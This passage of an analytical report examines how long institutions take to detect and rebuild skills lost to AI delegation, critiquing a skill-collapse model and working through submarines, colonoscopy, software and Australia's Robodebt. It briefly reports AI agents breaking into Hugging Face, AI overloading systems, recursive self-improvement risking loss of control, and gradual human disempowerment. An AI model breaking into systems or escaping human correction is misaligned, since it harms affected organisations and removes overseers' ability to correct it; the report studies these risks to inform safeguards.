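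By 2009 the first Astute was 57 months late and the programme was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price, according to National Audit Office figures cited by RAND. Lost skill explains only part of the delay and overrun. The shipyard changed owners three times in less than five years, the ministry handed the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, and construction began with few drawings complete. RAND calls the gap between programmes "a big contributor" but doesn't estimate its share.

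Counted from August 2002, when the extent of the trouble became clear, R is almost five years to the launch and eight to commissioning. Both periods include construction time that even an experienced yard would have needed. They may also leave out some relearning, since the yard had been working on the design since 1997. Five to eight years is a reasonable range for an organisation that still has some experienced staff and can hire foreign experts, but it comes from a single case.

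Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, recommended keeping a core of designers through periods of low demand. The government later slowed the Astute programme, partly to save money in the short term and partly to avoid another gap in production. The slowdown added £200 million to the forecast cost and delayed the boats by an average of 28 months, according to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011*. Maintaining an ability can therefore be expensive too, though here it cost far less than the original overrun.

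### A model in which lost skills barely return

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose a mathematical model in which people can lose a skill almost permanently. It represents their capability with the equation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

- **H** is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and dH/dt is how fast it changes.
- **D** is the share of tasks delegated to AI, not the detection lag that D stands for elsewhere in this report.
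- **α** is the rate of learning and **β** the rate of forgetting.
- **ε** is a small capacity to learn even when existing capability is zero.

The part of the formula before the minus sign represents learning, and the part after it represents forgetting. Learning requires practice and gets faster as people become more capable, until they near their limit.

In a separate equation, people delegate more when AI outperforms them and when others delegate. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, starting at about 80% of full capability. People kept most of their skill when AI was below 80% of human level. Their average capability ended at 59% when AI was at 85% of human level, 16% when it was at 90%, and 5% when it was at 95%. The researchers put the threshold for collapse at about 85% of human level, with a range of 82% to 92% depending on the settings. They estimate from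 four exam and coding tests that GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023, which would mean AI passed the threshold more than three years ago.

Slow recovery in the model comes mainly from making learning depend on existing capability. With ε at 0.01 and no delegation, someone with no capability initially learns at a rate of only 0.01α. At half capability, the rate is about 25 times higher. Solving the equation gives the time from zero to half capability:

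time = ln[(0.5 + ε) ÷ 0.5ε] ÷ [α(1 + ε)]

The table uses the simulation's α of 0.05. The last row replaces the model's learning term with α(1 − H), so that beginners don't need existing skill to learn.

| Assumption | Time steps from zero to half capability |
|---|---|
| ε = 0 | Never |
| ε = 0.01 | 92 |
| ε = 0.10 | 45 |
| ε = 0.25 | 29 |
| Learning doesn't depend on existing capability | 14 |

Park and colleagues give a far longer time, about 2,000 steps, when ε is 0.01. That number equals 1/(αε), which would be the time to reach full capability if learning stayed at its initial speed, but in their equation learning speeds up. Elsewhere they give 77.8 steps, almost exactly what the equation produces for someone who starts at 1% instead of zero.

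This matters for the paper's claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. With the simulation's forgetting rate of 0.03 and complete delegation, capability takes 150 steps to fall from 90% to 1%, and 121 steps to climb back if people then stop delegating. Recovery is nearly impossible only if ε is zero or people keep delegating, and whether they can stop depends more on politics and competition than on learning.

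### Testing the model against beginners

Beginners learn from teachers, books and demonstrations, so they can improve quickly before they have any skill of their own. The oil-rig experiment allows a rough test. Students averaged four points out of 600 before training and 141 on their own by the end. The table compares their gains, taken from the curve Arthur and colleagues fitted to the scores, with the gains the model predicts between the same start and finish.

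| Step in training | Students' gain in points | Model's predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41 | 10 |
| Second | 35 | 21 |
| Third | 29 | 39 |
| Fourth | 23 | 67 |

The students improved fastest at the start, when the model predicts the slowest improvement. This is still true if full capability is set at 200 points instead of 600. A few hours with a simulation can't represent a whole profession, but the model's assumption fails in the one place where it can be tested with these data.

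The assumption makes more sense for a whole society. If nobody can do a job, nobody can teach it, and the calculation with one or ten teachers follows the same pattern as the model's early growth. Some skills also depend on others, as calculus depends on algebra, so students who let AI do their work in every subject might lack the basics they need to learn anything advanced. Recovery takes longer with fewer teachers, but it remains possible as long as there are some.

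### What the model's data can support

Park and colleagues fit the forgetting rate, β, separately for each of four fields, using one decline over one period. For colonoscopy, a 21% fall over 12 weeks gives β = −ln(1 − 0.21) ÷ 12, or about 0.02 a week. Any fall over any period would give some value of β, so the close match to the data isn't evidence for the model. The researchers acknowledge that fitting to one point leaves no data to test the fit. The formula also omits learning, so it can't support the claims about recovery or a threshold.

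Some of the declines are doubtful as well. The model treats the Polish doctors as using AI continuously, although they did almost half their examinations without it. It also treats a 38% failure rate among airline pilots as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years, and a correlation between GPS use and weaker spatial memory as a 30% decline.

The largest test uses 102 PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with each country's internet adoption standing in for the share of work delegated to AI. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores with three adjustable numbers. Two simpler models fit slightly better but need 16 and 30 adjustable numbers. The researchers prefer their own model because it has a lower BIC, a score that penalises complexity (521, against 547 and 541).

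That comparison may make the model look better than it is. Three shared numbers can hardly account for Indonesia starting so far below Finland, so the calculation presumably takes each country's first score as given. Counting those 15 starting scores as adjustable numbers would add about 69 points to the model's BIC and put it in last place.

Internet access is also a poor proxy for delegation to AI. It spread at the same time as smartphones and social media, and almost all these tests took place before ChatGPT existed. Most people in rich countries were online by 2018, yet average maths scores were still close to their 2003 level, and the model's curve for the OECD average has its largest error in 2018. Park and colleagues accept that the data can't establish a cause and describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from their equations.

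### Would one day in five be enough?

The most practical recommendation drawn from the model is that people do 20% of their tasks without AI. In the simulation with AI at 90% of human level, this raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305, which Park and colleagues correctly describe as 92% more than the baseline. They are wrong to say that it also preserves the majority of human capability, because people began at about 0.8 and so lost more than three-fifths of what they had. Even doing 40% of tasks without AI left them at 0.528.

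These results come from a model and depend heavily on how fast people learn. If people permanently do 20% of their work unaided, learning and forgetting balance at about 92% of full capability with the values the paper uses for colonoscopy (α = 1, β = 0.02), but below 1% with the simulation's values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03). The simulation itself ends between these two levels, partly because AI there covers only 70% of tasks, which leaves people more practice. An employer would have to measure how quickly its own staff learn and forget to know whether one day in five of unaided work was enough.

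## What can make correction impossible, and when

Britain could relearn how to build submarines because American designers were available to teach its shipyard and the government was willing to pay. The last workable start (S) comes when conditions like these no longer hold, which is as soon as any one of at least four things happens: the last competent teachers leave, employers install equipment and procedures that people can't run by hand, competitors make a return to human work too expensive, or the people harmed lose the power to order that return.

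### When the last teachers leave

The easiest date to estimate is when the last people who trained without AI will retire, because employers know roughly when people retire. In a profession with 40-year careers where everyone who starts from 2026 onwards has trained with AI, that would be around 2065.

A single employer may have far less time. If its hand-trained staff stay for four years on average, leave at random and can't be replaced, the expected wait until the last of k people has gone is:

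4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) years

That gives about 11.7 years for ten people and 14.4 years for 20, so doubling the group adds less than three years.

S ends before the last teachers leave, because trainees need time to learn from them. The invented port's S of 11 years ran until its last hand-trained planners retired in January 2038. That figure assumes new planners needed them only on the first day. If trainees need a teacher for two years, they have to start by January 2036, and S is nine years. With a detection lag (D) of eight years, the port has one year to spare instead of three.

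The teachers also have to be competent. A planner who last made a plan by hand in 2027 might need a refresher before teaching anyone in 2035.

An organisation that loses its own teachers can still rebuild a skill if people elsewhere do the same work by hand. The best evidence comes from two cases with opposite outcomes. The US Navy could learn from people outside the service who still used sextants, but nobody outside the American warhead programme could teach it how to make Fogbank, a classified material. Outside teachers are less likely to exist if all of an organisation's competitors adopt AI at about the same time.

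### When people can't run the equipment

Purchase records can show when an employer loses the ability to run its machines manually. Suppose the port buys driverless cranes in 2031 that accept instructions only from the planning software. Its planners would then have no way to carry out a plan of their own, however good it was. If an employer's machines last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, half will need replacing within ten years. The replacement schedule therefore shows how soon the manual controls could disappear.

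Losing them usually lengthens the rebuilding time (R) without making rebuilding impossible. If the port needs three years to refit its cranes and can train planners at the same time, R stays at five years. If trainees need the refitted cranes to practise on, R becomes eight years, and the port regains its ability 16 years after delegation, which is four years too late.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the general problem as lock-in, in which sunk costs, routines and the need to fit in with others make an early choice hard to reverse. An act of 1846 settled Britain's dispute over railway gauges, and the Civil War did much to standardise American railways, which had used more than 20 incompatible gauges. A railway that later wanted its old gauge back would have had to rebuild its track and do without its neighbours' wagons. The example shows why such choices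 last, but not when delegation to AI would become hard to reverse.

It is harder to say when procedures could make correction impossible than when machines could. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could come to draft laws that suit machines and that people can't understand without AI. An official might then keep the legal right to decide a case but be unable to work out what the rules require.

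Growth in volume can also make correction impossible. Suppose 200 officials used to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year, and with AI the agency decides a million. If the system fails, the same officials working at their old speed can handle only a tenth of the claims. The agency still nominally has a manual fallback, and only a drill that counts cases per day would show how few claims it can handle.

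### When going back costs too much

A firm that takes work back from AI will usually have higher costs than rivals that don't. Suppose its profit is 10% of revenue, and the extra cost of doing the work without AI starts at zero and grows each year by 2.5% of revenue as rivals' AI improves. After four years, taking the work back would wipe out the profit, unless customers would pay more for human work. The firm can look up its profit margin in its accounts, but it has to guess how fast the extra cost will grow, because that depends on how AI improves.

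Most firms seem to be far from this point. Few of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen any effect of AI on productivity, so most of their firms would lose little if they stopped using it today.

AI companies face stronger pressure. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that none of them wants to slow down first, because rivals would win over its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Yet in 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, so competition doesn't rule out every precaution that slows a company down. But giving up a tool for good is a much bigger sacrifice than pausing for a few weeks.

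Competition mainly stops a firm from correcting course alone. A government can require every firm in a country to keep some work in human hands, which raises costs for all of them. It may hesitate if foreign firms don't face the same rule, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states to feel similar pressure in defence and economic planning. For a whole industry, S therefore depends on whether anyone still has the power and will to impose such a rule.

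### When the people harmed can't order a return

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. AI could reduce all these needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their citizens. They also expect AI to help states predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government.

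Several measures could help date this loss, including the share of government revenue that comes from people's earnings and spending, how much of the police and army could keep working if their human members refused, and whether an agency would obey a court order to switch off a system. Budget statistics already cover the revenue share. If it started at 80% and fell by two points a year, it would reach 50% after 15 years. But nobody knows whether 50% is the critical level, and Iran's oil income didn't prevent a revolution in 1979.

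*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates government after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In the simulation, people's ability to contest AI decisions falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to challenge decisions. Because the simulation assumes AGI has already arrived, these years don't start today. They also follow from equations in which each loss speeds up the others, and they don't measure any real institution.

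Sahoo concludes that the safeguards delay the outcome without changing it. But the extra ten to 15 years matter a great deal for whether a loss is noticed in time, because they leave room for another round of the adult skills survey, which is held every ten years.

In the paper's account of how institutions decline, governments attend to visible crises, and the analysts who could have forecast slower problems leave or spend their time on emergencies. If that is right, the same process makes S earlier and the recognition time (C) longer.

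### Whether one institution can rescue another

The state might not protect people if the economy stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can influence one another against people's interests as easily as in their favor. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes.

They also argue that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can afford to live, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more control over the state would help limit that power, but it would also let any influence AI had on voters' opinions affect the state.

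This argument doesn't establish how strong those incentives are. Many pensioners already live mainly on money from the state, yet politicians court them because they vote. The argument therefore holds only if votes come to matter less, which is the hardest part to measure.

Jedlička argues that these scenarios include the feedback effects that make disempowerment worse but few that would hold it back, and that they treat people as "relatively static onlookers". He expects people to organise and resist, as the Luddites, English textile workers, did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a loss everywhere at once less likely.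 A country that adopts late might supply teachers to the others.

He adds that people may act before very powerful AI exists because they expect it. He calls this a "social singularity" if their reaction is strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or governments regulate it. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

Jedlička concedes, however, that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power and delay change for decades. He also concedes that some harms, such as those of fossil fuels, become clear only once they are entrenched. He imagines "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on AI and who would fight to keep it. Resistance is likely, but it could therefore fail or come too late.

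### Whether resistance has to wait for evidence

People can resist a harm they feel without waiting for anyone to measure it. Someone who loses a job to software knows it the same day. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centres merged in 2026 with alarm about an attack that July. In the attack, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* traces that autumn's political debate to the resignation of one junior researcher at Anthropic, though it says his warning may only have been the last straw. Neither account mentions a test score or a survey of skills.

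For harms of this kind, D can be close to zero, and Jedlička's objection is strong. Lost skill is different because the people affected often don't feel it. The accountants at AccComp had nothing to protest about while their software worked, and a patient whose doctor misses a growth usually doesn't know about it.

Resistance to AI may still preserve skills by accident. If writers win a rule that people must write the scripts, they also stay in practice. But a campaign against data centres doesn't identify which of a hospital's doctors need retraining, so the hospital still has to test them.

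Workers can resist most effectively while employers still need them, but that is also when there is least evidence of lost capacity. By the time the evidence is good, a strike may no longer cost the employer much. People who act early therefore have to persuade others with forecasts.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses laws proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Such a law would respond to an expected danger without waiting for statistics. It could postpone the point at which competition or lost political power makes it impossible to return work to people, but it wouldn't stop those who can teach that work from retiring.

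### How much time slow adoption gives

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took a long time to spread. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *ai is not normal technology*, agrees with them that benchmark scores don't always reflect usefulness, that capable systems can be unreliable, and that organisations adopt new tools slowly where safety is at stake. But the critic still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

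Narayanan (2026) has since added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, saying the comparison holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. Even then, he doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly. In October, he still argued that AI is a normal technology on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, agrees that people are adopting generative AI in an ordinary, even boring, way.

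Slow adoption postpones the loss but also makes it harder to detect, and the table shows which effect is larger. The table is based on the assumptions that rebuilding becomes unworkable once a yearly measure of capacity has fallen by ten points, and that those in charge take three years to accept a confirmed decline. The time needed to confirm a decline comes from the formula by Weatherhead and colleagues, with the same noise and correlation as before.

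| Loss per year | Ten points lost (S) | Decline confirmed | Decline accepted (D) | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 years | 6.2 years | 9.2 years | None, 4.2 years late |
| 1 point | 10 years | 9.9 years | 12.9 years | None, 2.9 years late |
| 0.5 points | 20 years | 15.7 years | 18.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.2 points | 50 years | 29 years | 32 years | 18 years |

Halving the speed of the loss doubles S but lengthens the wait for a confirmed decline by only about 59%, so slower adoption helps on balance. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But the ten points and the three years are invented. With these values, the outcome changes at a loss of about 0.6 points a year, and no one yet knows whether AI causes loss faster or slower than such a threshold.

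A single office can also adopt a technology quickly while the economy as a whole adopts it slowly. AccComp's depreciation program and the Navy's GPS were normal technologies, yet both organisations gave up abilities they later found they wanted.

Adapting to AI may not preserve the old abilities. Narayanan expects jobs to change radically and urges people to build skills that complement AI. That is sensible career advice, but someone who follows it will probably spend less time practising the tasks AI does.

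### What forecasts of AI progress can date

In April 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as his median date for an "automated coder", a system that could take over all the programming at an AI company (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Lifland and Halstead). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI.

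They disagree less than the gap of more than 20 years suggests. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated coder has to master only one. The panel's 2050 estimate is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

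Some other recent statements favour early dates. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its successor without people at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not, so his statement is not a median forecast.

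None of these dates is S, because they concern what AI will be able to do. Employers still have to adopt it, and only then do people begin to lose practice. If work is handed over only once AI can do it:

last workable start, as a calendar date = date AI can do the work + time to adopt it + S

If adoption takes three years and S is 11 years, the port's original value, the mid-2028 forecast gives a date of mid-2042 and the 2050 forecast gives 2064. For work that people have already handed over, such as much of Google's programming, the time until S has already started, whichever forecast is right.

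The pace of AI progress also affects some causes of a lost start more than others. People who learned to work by hand before 2026 will reach retirement age by about 2065 regardless of that pace, although employers may dismiss them sooner if AI improves quickly. Competitors' costs and the state's need for its citizens could change much faster. Retirements and equipment purchases will probably set S if progress is slow, but cost or lost political power could set it first if progress is fast.

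Recursive self-improvement could bring S forward in another way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that it might increase the risk of people losing control over AI systems. If people lost control, nobody could order the work returned to people, however many skilled people were left.

### When people will need the ability

The date of need (N) is usually a matter of chance. The port takes 13 years to detect its loss and rebuild, so a 2% yearly chance of a serious need gives a 23% risk of being caught unprepared, and a 10% yearly chance gives a 75% risk. An employer can start with its own record of outages to estimate the yearly chance, but that record covers only failures that have already happened.

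Better AI doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. Mowshowitz describes a rise in incidents in one week of late 2026, including some in which AI overloaded a system or rushed software patching crashed it. A failure that lasts a day may require only a few people who can cope, but the loss of a supplier may require a whole trained department. N should therefore be reported with how long people would have to manage and how much of the work they would have to do.

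Successful resistance to AI can also create the need for human capacity. If a government responds to public anger by banning a system overnight, N is the day of the ban. Jedlička thinks unrest could erupt seemingly "out of the blue" after years of calm, which would give employers no time to prepare. The port, with an R of five years, would need at least five years' notice of a ban. Proposals to slow AI development mostly avoid this problem because, as 80,000 Hours points out, people could keep using today's systems while companies stopped building more powerful ones.

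### Skills that nobody will need again

If nobody will need a skill again, N never arrives, and it doesn't matter how long it takes to detect the loss or rebuild the skill. This is a reasonable view of many skills, and maintaining all of them would waste people's time.

However, it depends on a forecast of N, and the forecast can be wrong, as the Navy's was with the sextant. (Cases like this get more attention than the many skills that lapsed without trouble.) When the need is unlikely but possible, the decision can depend on the cost of keeping the skill. Suppose the port spends $200,000 a year to keep two planners in practice, and a long outage without them would cost $10 million. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of such an outage is above 2% a year.

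The objection doesn't apply to the ability to judge an AI system's work, because people need that ability for as long as the system runs. Someone at the port has to decide every day whether to accept the software's plan. Judging may take less skill than doing the work, since a good restaurant critic can be a poor cook. But it still takes some skill, as the missing step at AccComp showed.

A second AI system could check the first, but people would still have to know how many errors it misses. If the first system makes errors in 1% of cases and the checker misses a tenth of them, undetected errors remain in 0.1% of cases. If the checker misses half, perhaps because both systems learned from the same data, they remain in 0.5%. Only someone who can recognise the errors independently can tell which is happening.

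Being able to notice a system's fault is different from being able to overrule the system. Most of the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues noticed the faulty altimeter but did not act on it. In an institution, the person overruling a system also needs authority, time and some protection.

People also need to be able to change what a system is for. Sahoo gives the example of systems built around the values of 2026 and still pursuing them in 2050, after people's views have changed. Better performance doesn't solve this, because the system would only get better at pursuing the wrong goals.

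If people gave up the power to overrule an AI because they wrongly judged it wise enough, they would no longer have the power they needed to correct the mistake. A sufficiently wise AI might judge better than people and make that power obsolete, but people would have to decide whether it was wise enough before they gave the power up. Whether to hand over power at all was disputed in late 2026, when critics accused Anthropic of planning to do so, a position they called "Handoverism". Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, thinks the company has no plan.

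## Adding up the delays in three cases

Rebuilding can begin in time if D ≤ S and finish in time if D + R ≤ N. Researchers have seldom measured these quantities, so the tables below label each value as measured, inferred or assumed. "Measured" means someone recorded the dates or results in the case itself. "Inferred" means the value was calculated from records of the same kind of work, and "assumed" means it was guessed or borrowed from different work. All values are in years.

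Low values of A, B, C and R make the tests easier to pass, while low values of S and N make them harder. For colonoscopy and software, the most favourable combination therefore combines the low delays with the high values of S and N, and the least favourable does the reverse.

### Colonoscopy

Almost 45 months passed between when the first Polish centre adopted detection software and the August 2025 article that reported a fall in unaided detection. The apparent loss developed over about three and a half of those months, and collecting the records took another seven or eight. The remaining 33 or so were recognition time (C).

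Some specialists knew sooner. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review from February 2025, already reported a fall from 28.4% to 22.1%, close to the final figure of 22.4%. But the finding was not widely accepted once it was published. The Japanese study that found no decline had gone online as an accepted manuscript 24 days before the Polish article, so a hospital looking for evidence that August would have found conflicting results. In September 2026, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* still described the studies as inconsistent. C is therefore at least 2.8 years and may not be over.

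| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, loss time | 0.3, measured (cause disputed) | 3, inferred | 10, assumed |
| B, hidden time | 0.3, inferred | 0.6, measured | 5, assumed |
| C, recognition time | 2.3, inferred | 2.8, measured (to publication) | 6, assumed |
| R, rebuilding time | 0.3, assumed | 1, inferred | 3, inferred |
| S, last workable start | 10, inferred | 20, assumed | 35, assumed |
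| N, date of need | 0, measured | 10, assumed | 20, assumed |

The values of R come from research on trainees that Pedersen and colleagues cite. In one study, trainees' detection rates stopped changing after their first 300 examinations, or a year's work at 300 a year. Another study put the thresholds for adequate detection at 325 examinations of men and 539 of women, or almost three years' work at that rate if a trainee needs both.

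The low value of S comes from the Polish doctors' average experience of 27.6 years. If careers last 40 years, the average doctor has about 12 years left, and trainees may need a teacher for two of those years. The low value of N is zero because these centres did about half their examinations without the software, so patients needed the doctors' unaided skill from the first day.

With the middle values, D is 6.4 years and S is 20, which leaves more than 13 years to spare. D + R is 7.4 years, so rebuilding also finishes before an N of ten. With the Polish dates alone, D is 3.7 years, and rebuilding could begin in time even with the lowest S. Starting to rebuild looks feasible because experienced doctors are still there to teach and a hospital can switch the software off for a day. With the least favourable values, D is 21 years and S is ten, so rebuilding would start too late, but these values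 describe a hospital that loses the skill over a decade and hardly ever tests for it.

The Japanese result casts doubt on whether experienced doctors lose any skill. If they don't, A is undefined and there is nothing to repair. The middle value of A, three years, is a minimum based on that result, and it assumes that a loss came just after the study ended. This value makes D longer than the Polish dates do, because more of the teachers' remaining careers will have passed before anyone can detect a slow loss.

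Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies can be reconciled if any effect fades once doctors stop using the software, in which case R would be short. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped completely. Pedersen and colleagues also question the Japanese result, because three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss.

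S could also be longer than the table suggests. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to others who had trained conventionally. The AI group later did better on quality measures, though the study covered only six doctors. If that result also holds when the software is off, these trainees could become teachers themselves.

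### Software development

Programmers delegated their work to AI much faster than endoscopists did. If delegation is dated from when AI began to write most new code, it happened at Google in about fall 2025. Beginners may have delegated even more. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, cites research by Hibi in which AI supported 70% to 80% of the programming done by people aged 16 to 25.

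Researchers mostly ask programmers about their skills and rarely test them unaided. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents reported significant learning benefits from AI and another 32.1% reported some. Only 44.5% mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI code, so many respondents presumably still check it. But one interviewee said that when they meet a problem, they now think first about how to explain it to the AI. People can learn a lot from a tool and still get worse at working without it, and an opinion survey can't show whether this has happened.

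| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, loss time | 0.5, assumed | 2, assumed | 10, assumed |
| B, hidden time | 0.75, assumed | 5, assumed | 8, assumed |
| C, recognition time | 1, assumed | 3, assumed | 6, assumed |
| R, rebuilding time | 0.5, assumed | 2, assumed | 4, inferred |
| S, last workable start | 4, assumed | 12, assumed | 37, inferred |
| N, date of need | 2, assumed | 10, assumed | 30, assumed |

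None of these values is measured. The low A is how long people took to lose half their gain in accuracy on physical skills without practice, and the middle A is how long they took with some practice. The middle B comes from AccComp, the accounting firm that took at least seven years to discover its loss, and assumes that two of those years were A. The middle C is roughly how long the aviation and colonoscopy findings took. The high R is the length of a four-year degree, and the middle R is half that because people relearn faster than they learn.

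The middle value of S is for a firm that can't replace its 20 hand-trained programmers, the last of whom leaves after about 14 years. The high value is for a firm that can hire hand-trained programmers from the whole profession until about 2065. Both values allow two years for teaching.

With the middle values, D is ten years and S is 12, so the firm can begin in time. But D + R is 12 years and N is ten, so it finishes two years late.

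Whether the firm can begin in time depends mainly on S. If it can hire hand-trained programmers from elsewhere, S is 37 years and even the longest D, 24 years, is short enough. If competition makes a return to human work too expensive after four years, the middle D is six years too long. A manager therefore needs to know both how quickly the firm's staff are forgetting and whether it could still hire and afford hand-trained programmers.

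The dispute over junior hiring matters less for S. Someone who learned to program in 2015 could teach until about 2055 whether or not firms hire beginners now. Fewer beginners would mainly slow the rebuilding. A firm that needs 100 new programmers and recruits 20 a year takes five years to find them, or a little over six if it recruits a fifth fewer each year.

### Influence over public decisions

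No government has published a record of its citizens losing influence to AI, but Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a democracy can take to correct an automated decision. Robodebt used fixed rules rather than AI to recover welfare overpayments. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and then lived on benefits. The scheme would spread that income evenly over the year, at $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 with no earnings. Unless the person could prove otherwise, it would claim back benefits for those 13 fortnights. Staff had previously examined such cases and could ask employers for information. According to the University of Sydney (2023), the government raised 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000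 people.

The dates below come mainly from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), as retold in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

| Date | Step | Years since approval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme | 0 |
| End of 2016 | Heavy public criticism of errors and possible illegality | 1.8 |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman finds that the scheme follows the law | 2.0 |
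| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that parts of it don't | 4.5 |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts solely from averaged income | 4.6 |
| November 2020 | The government settles a class action | 5.6 |
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission reports | 8.3 |

The starting date depends on the source. Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, dates the pilot to early 2015, while Victoria Legal Aid begins its timeline in late 2016. By then the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ. Correction took almost five years from the pilot, or about three years from the late 2016 expansion.

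Some officials knew of the problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to the cabinet committee didn't mention averaging. The pilot's results then implied that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong, according to passages of the Royal Commission's report reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. For these officials, B was close to zero and nearly all the delay was C.

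The scheme ran for almost three more years after the public criticism. The Royal Commission found that officials had deceived the Ombudsman, and in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of them had done so intentionally. Whiteford (2021) concludes that the government ignored evidence of illegality as early as 2017. A private law firm also cast doubt on the scheme in 2018, according to Civil Service World.

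Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, but the Royal Commission listed the tribunal among the checks that failed to hinder the scheme. It recommended publishing the tribunal's first-level decisions on important points of law, since an unpublished ruling helps one claimant but leaves others unaware of the problem. According to BTW Media, the case that brought the change in late 2019 never went to a contested trial because the government agreed to the court's orders.

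Voters re-elected the same government in 2016 and 2019 while the scheme was running. The inquiry began only after a new government took office in 2022. Correcting the scheme took years even though courts, newspapers and elections still worked.

The Robodebt case shows how long a government took to recognise a visible harm. Victims received letters demanding money, and the law provided a standard for judging whether the debts were valid. But citizens aren't notified when they lose influence over a policy, and there is no legal minimum against which a court could judge their loss. The scheme does show that hundreds of thousands of people can have too little influence to stop a mistake quickly. However, officials and ministers were the main obstacles, and nobody measured whether citizens had more influence before the scheme than after it.

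The next table therefore uses Robodebt only for C and the low R. The other values are based on a hypothetical yearly index of public influence, with the same noise as the yearly series in the trend calculations. The index falls by two points a year in the first column, one in the second and half a point in the third. A is the time it takes to fall five points, and S is the time it takes to fall ten.

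| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, loss time | 2.5, assumed | 5, assumed | 10, assumed |
| B, hidden time | 3.7, assumed | 4.9, assumed | 5.7, assumed |
| C, recognition time | 2.9, inferred | 3.9, inferred | 6.5, inferred |
| R, rebuilding time | 3, inferred | 10, assumed | 20, assumed |
| S, last workable start | 5, assumed | 10, assumed | 20, assumed |
| N, date of need | 0, assumed | 3, assumed | 10, assumed |

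The three values of C are the times from the criticism at the end of 2016 to the end of averaging, to the settlement and to the Royal Commission's report. The low R is the time from that report to 2026. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had by then carried out the recommended changes to budgeting and to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman. Changing those procedures is much easier than it would be for citizens to regain influence over a government that no longer needs them. The middle N is the time to the next election in a country that votes every three years.

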